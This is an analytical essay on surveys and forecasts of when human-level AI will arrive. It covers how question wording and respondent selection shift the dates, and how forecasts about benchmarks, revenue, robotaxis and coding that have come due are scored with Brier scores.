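Both problems affect the survey that Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they approached 549 people and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. Of those who replied, 72 had attended conferences on AGI. Another group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose participants included about 15 from a workshop on the web and philosophy. The median respondent saw an even chance that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050.

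AI Impacts instead invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

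The table shows when the combined answers reach a 50 per cent chance. The dates up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last column is for a differently worded question about the automation of all occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Wait for HLMI | All occupations |
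|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues held similar views to the others, so the change of sample does not explain the shift.

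The researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The 2042 forecast therefore predates the models released in 2025 and 2026.

Expert forecasts have sometimes stayed the same or moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, about the same as in 2016. Among researchers who had also answered in 2016, the combined date for a 50 per cent chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

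### How the question changes the date

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap.

Nobody knows the cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a difficult job in detail may make full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

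A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would reach given probabilities, such as 50 per cent, and the other half for the probability of HLMI within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group put the 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. The headline figure of 24 years combines the two.

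To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast of n people is the average:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50 per cent. This could happen because every respondent gives the event an even chance of occurring by that year, or because half are certain that it will have occurred by then and half are certain that it won't.

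Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. When he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations from the 2023 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A single headline date hides how widely the experts disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent.

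### Who answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Response rates are 10 to 21 per cent, so those who don't reply could easily hold different views.

In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, Grace says that AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people left because they disliked the questions. AI Impacts also compared participants with non-participants. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so their underrepresentation made the combined date slightly too late.

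Researchers at the leading AI companies, who may expect faster progress, are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Among the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but only 39 per cent of American adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Company staff see unreleased models, but they chose to work at these companies and have a financial interest in their success, so their confidence is hard to interpret.

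### The 2026 panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, alongside "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

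The panel forecast whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the experts' probability that it will, gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so their overall estimate reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. This is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

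The experts' date is much later than the 2042 date from AI Impacts, although their definition of AGI is less demanding. Their AGI must outperform most professionals, but it need not do physical work and may cost more than people, whereas HLMI must outperform people at every task. The difference in dates therefore probably has more to do with who answered and how the question was asked than with the definitions. The panel's question also depends on a future vote, and experts might take years to agree that a system qualifies.

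The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it had reported a forecast of how many panellists would choose a particular scenario as if it were a probability. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build a public record. To count as the first general AI system in its question on the subject, a machine must pass several tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. Participants choose to take part, so they are not a sample of any profession.

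Under an easier definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. On that definition, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The poll is small, but its respondents evidently had in mind a less capable machine than one that beats professionals in every office job.

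### "AI has always been twenty years away"

People often dismiss forecasts of human-level AI by arguing that experts in every decade have said it was twenty years away and been wrong, so today's experts must be wrong too.

The surveys contradict the claim that experts have always expected AI in twenty years. The median wait was 50 years in 1972, about 30 to 40 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 45 years in 2016. Only the latest, 18 years, fits the claim. If the wait were always twenty years, the expected date would move one year later each year, but in the AI Impacts surveys it moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

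Quotations give a different impression partly because people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it than people who think it will take a century, and journalists have more reason to quote them.

Collections of quotations also count the same opinions repeatedly. Between 1959 and 1970, Good gave at least three dates, and historians cite Simon's twenty-year forecast from both 1960 and 1965. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Quotations from 1999, 2005 and 2009 would put AI 30, 24 and 20 years away and look like three forecasts, although he never changed the date. To show that AI keeps receding, critics need people who repeatedly postponed their predicted dates. Good did, and the researchers whom AI Impacts first surveyed in 2016 gave later dates when they answered again in 2019. In the surveys since 2022, the predicted dates have moved earlier.

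Even if every expert had always predicted AI in twenty years, that would not show that AI is far away now. Someone who forecasts rain every day gives no useful information about the weather, so their forecast is no reason to expect sunshine either. If experts say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, the date has to be estimated from other evidence, which might point to an earlier date or a later one.

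Giving the same wait every year is not necessarily irrational either. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4 per cent. The median wait is then twenty years, and it is still twenty years after any number of years without success. But a long run of failures does count against so high a chance. At that rate, the probability of no human-level AI in the seventy years from 1956 to 2026 is

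2^(−70/20) ≈ 0.09

With a median wait of fifty years, the probability of waiting at least seventy years is 2^(−70/50), or 0.38, so the long wait favours the slower rate by about four to one. This is a reason to distrust a constant twenty-year forecast, but the calculation assumes that the yearly chance of success was the same in 1956 as in 2026. If progress in computing power and algorithms has raised that chance, the early failures are much weaker evidence about the next twenty years.

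The failed forecasts are stronger evidence that experts were overconfident than that any particular new date is right. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should greatly widen their ranges, which means allowing for earlier arrival as well as later. Adding years to every forecast would assume that experts always expect AI too soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over the previous 18 months was faster than AI experts and superforecasters had expected, so adding years would have made their recent forecasts worse.

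## Scoring recent forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until such AI arrives or the deadline passes. But in the past decade forecasters have made narrower predictions about test scores, sales and driverless cars, and many of these have come due. Some predicted progress years too late, and others years too early.

### A worked Brier score

Forecasters call the squared-error rule for probabilities the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. If f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0, the score is

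B = (f − o)²

In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, so they scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. AI experts had given it an 8.6 per cent chance and scored 0.84.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. Even that best score is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.09 for an event with a 10 per cent chance. Since some questions are easier than others, Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

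For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters give a range of values with percentiles. If they judge their own uncertainty well, the result will exceed their 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

### Forecasts and outcomes

MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, and LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is a set of difficult programming problems. The Putnam is a contest for university students.

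| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest forecasters, 2021 | Best MATH score in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | yes |
| AI experts, 2022 | IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | yes |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI matches the best Putnam entrants | about 2050 | 2025, on a past paper |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
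| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon in 2026 | 24 hours | at least 16 hours by March |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | not across the whole job |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | none that year |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | not across the industry |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

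### Where progress beat the forecasts

The MATH forecast comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, started in August 2021. His group had created the benchmark, and the best model then solved 6.9 per cent of the problems. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a website that pays people for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the actual score was in the far tail of their predictions. They had expected models to score just over 50 per cent in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but models reached that level three years early. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters predicted 57 per cent and the result was 68.

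The forecasts for the 2022 MATH score were too low only because Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3 per cent, on 30 June 2022, the day they came due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if Google had waited until July, the 2022 forecasts would have been too high. The forecasts for the following years would still have been far too low.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter, but this doesn't explain the whole miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They had no such limit, yet they put only about a 25 per cent chance on a score above 50.3 per cent by then. Progress was slower than predicted in one of the contest's four areas, recognising images altered to fool the model.

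The surprise mostly did not recur in the second year, evidently because forecasters who had seen one jump allowed for another. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt also scored his own forecasts. The new MATH record of 69.6 per cent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about equally well, but Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU.

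The IMO forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists discussed their disagreements in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had come due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened on the IMO and three AI benchmarks, while AI experts had given 24.6 per cent. If we treat each of the four as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the AI experts. But all four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so they count as fewer than four independent failures.

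Some milestones in AI Impacts' surveys were reached even further ahead of forecast. In 2016 researchers thought AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. But these are the striking cases, and the same researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, which didn't happen. When Patrick Levermore scored the survey's milestones in 2023, he judged that ten had been reached, compared with the nine the forecasts implied. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, a little better than giving every milestone a 50 per cent chance would have scored.

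The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The set had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026, and the model gave five. A reader noted that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The jump in what AI could do was therefore smaller than it looks from the scores.

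Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, published her forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January. Her median for the longest 50 per cent time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra, who now works at METR, had raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR cannot reliably measure horizons that long with its original tasks, so her first forecast may never get an exact score. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was much closer. She predicted 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September.

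She also listed five tasks that she was 80 per cent sure AI would manage by the end of 2026 and five harder ones that she thought 20 per cent likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 IMO, and it had probably made a simple two-hour story game. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party unaided, and a wedding for 100 guests was clearly out of reach. The hardest mathematical task, writing a publishable paper, was borderline, because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions but explained its work poorly. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. However, she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

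### Where forecasts ran ahead

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but both deadlines have now passed. Software matches specialists at finding some conditions on some kinds of scan, but none can do all of a radiologist's work, and American hospitals offered a record number of training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice applied to the whole profession, and because doctors take years to qualify, a country that followed it would now have too few radiologists.

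Carmakers missed their dates in a similar way. In 2016 Ford promised a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021, and in 2022 it closed the company that was developing the technology. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast of driverless taxis in one sunny city by 2021 would have been right. By the spring of 2025 Waymo was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week.

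Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code. In October 2025 Google, which has some of the best coding models, put its own share at about half, so the prediction failed for the industry. It came much closer at Anthropic, which reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure doesn't show that even Anthropic had reached 90 per cent fourteen months after the forecast, and it is well short of "essentially all". It also covers only the writing of code, and engineers still decide what to build and check the result.

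*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its writers have graded its predictions by comparing how long each development took with how long the scenario allowed. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months, by June 2025. The rise took about six months, a third of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted, but AI had sped up research much less than predicted.

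The overall figure of 65 per cent is an average across categories, and other ways of combining the scores give different results. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75 per cent and the median 84, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. One category also had two possible scores, because a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Time horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by the model behind it.

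In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with 75 as a working figure. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, so the higher estimate doesn't prove that AI caught up. Their largest error was about public concern, which had hardly risen in the poll they used. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

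Two results published since October give conflicting evidence about *AI 2027*, which projected that AI would make research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR reported in November that development at Anthropic was running about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though this figure is very uncertain. The blogger Zvi considers this several months ahead of the scenario, and adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam, however, found that the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete reliably at work have lengthened far more slowly than the scenario projected.

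A score of 75 per cent does not quite measure how accurate the writers' beliefs were. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so he roughly expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the story.

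### Are tests underestimated and uses overestimated?

Forecasters may underestimate test scores and overestimate how much AI will do in the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly argued that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict.

The examples above can't establish this because of how they were selected. The 14 per cent forecast for 2026, for instance, was included before its deadline, when it could only have proved too low. Benchmark designers also choose problems that current models fail, so scores have little room to fall. Lists of bold public claims have the opposite bias, because they leave out people who say that a profession will be much the same in five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it considers the loudest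 predictions. Of the five it has settled, it counts four as misses, including Hinton's and Amodei's, and one as a success, the prediction of an IMO gold medal by 2025.

A fairer test is a set of questions fixed in advance that all come due at the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of one, a survey of 421 people, most of whom answered around the end of 2024.

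| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
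| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The pattern largely disappears here. The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue, the best measure of use in the list, by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, as the more optimistic forecasters would have, gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion, but she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark.

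Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that a chatbot could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 per cent for each.

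These forecasters were not typical. Most came through a newsletter and posts about AI forecasting, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts may have been accurate only because they expected fast progress and progress was fast that year. But those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than the rest.

The fast forecasts in the first table all required AI to take over nearly the whole of something. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and AI has a 90 per cent chance of mastering each by a given date, independently of the others. On average it will master nine, but the chance that it masters all ten is only 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. Companies can sell a product that does nine of the ten tasks, so revenue can exceed the forecasts while the people who do the job keep it. The simple pattern fails because "use in the world" covers both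 revenue and the replacement of workers.

### Superforecasters, experts and trend lines

Only the persuasion tournament scored superforecasters, experts and simple rules on the same questions. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, as they also did in Steinhardt's comparison of the MATH and MMLU forecasts. On green technology, experts were more overoptimistic. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect more progress, which makes their forecasts more accurate in fields that move fast.

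Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but not enough to beat trend extension. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, neither of which describes AI benchmarks.

Extending trends is also difficult for AI. In 2021 the MATH benchmark was new and had hardly any trend to extend. For time horizons, forecasters have to choose between trends. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending that to the end of 2026 gives about 18 hours at the seven-month doubling time measured since 2019, and about 110 hours at the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024. Cotra mostly trusted the seven-month trend and added a few hours in case growth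 had sped up. Within two months, she had moved her forecast close to 110 hours.

Todd scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were almost the only ones who were too optimistic, and in his view only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction about code may fit that rule at Anthropic but not elsewhere.

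### Machines as forecasters

People have also predicted when AI systems will forecast better than the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one or two. On the institute's test, ForecastBench, superforecasters then led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that summary, arguing that the full survey report gives a very different picture.

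In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had caught up with superforecasters. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes what this means. On some of the test's questions, forecasters see the current betting-market price, which is itself a good forecast. Among forecasters with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none beat it convincingly. A program that copied the price would therefore rank near the top without predicting anything.

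A separate contest supports the claim of near-equality. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, so Silver's estimate already looks much too slow. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

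In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the questions that had come due was almost unrelated to forecasters' beliefs about the long-term risks, so better short-term forecasters would help less with the larger question than one might hope. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts gave it 9 per cent.
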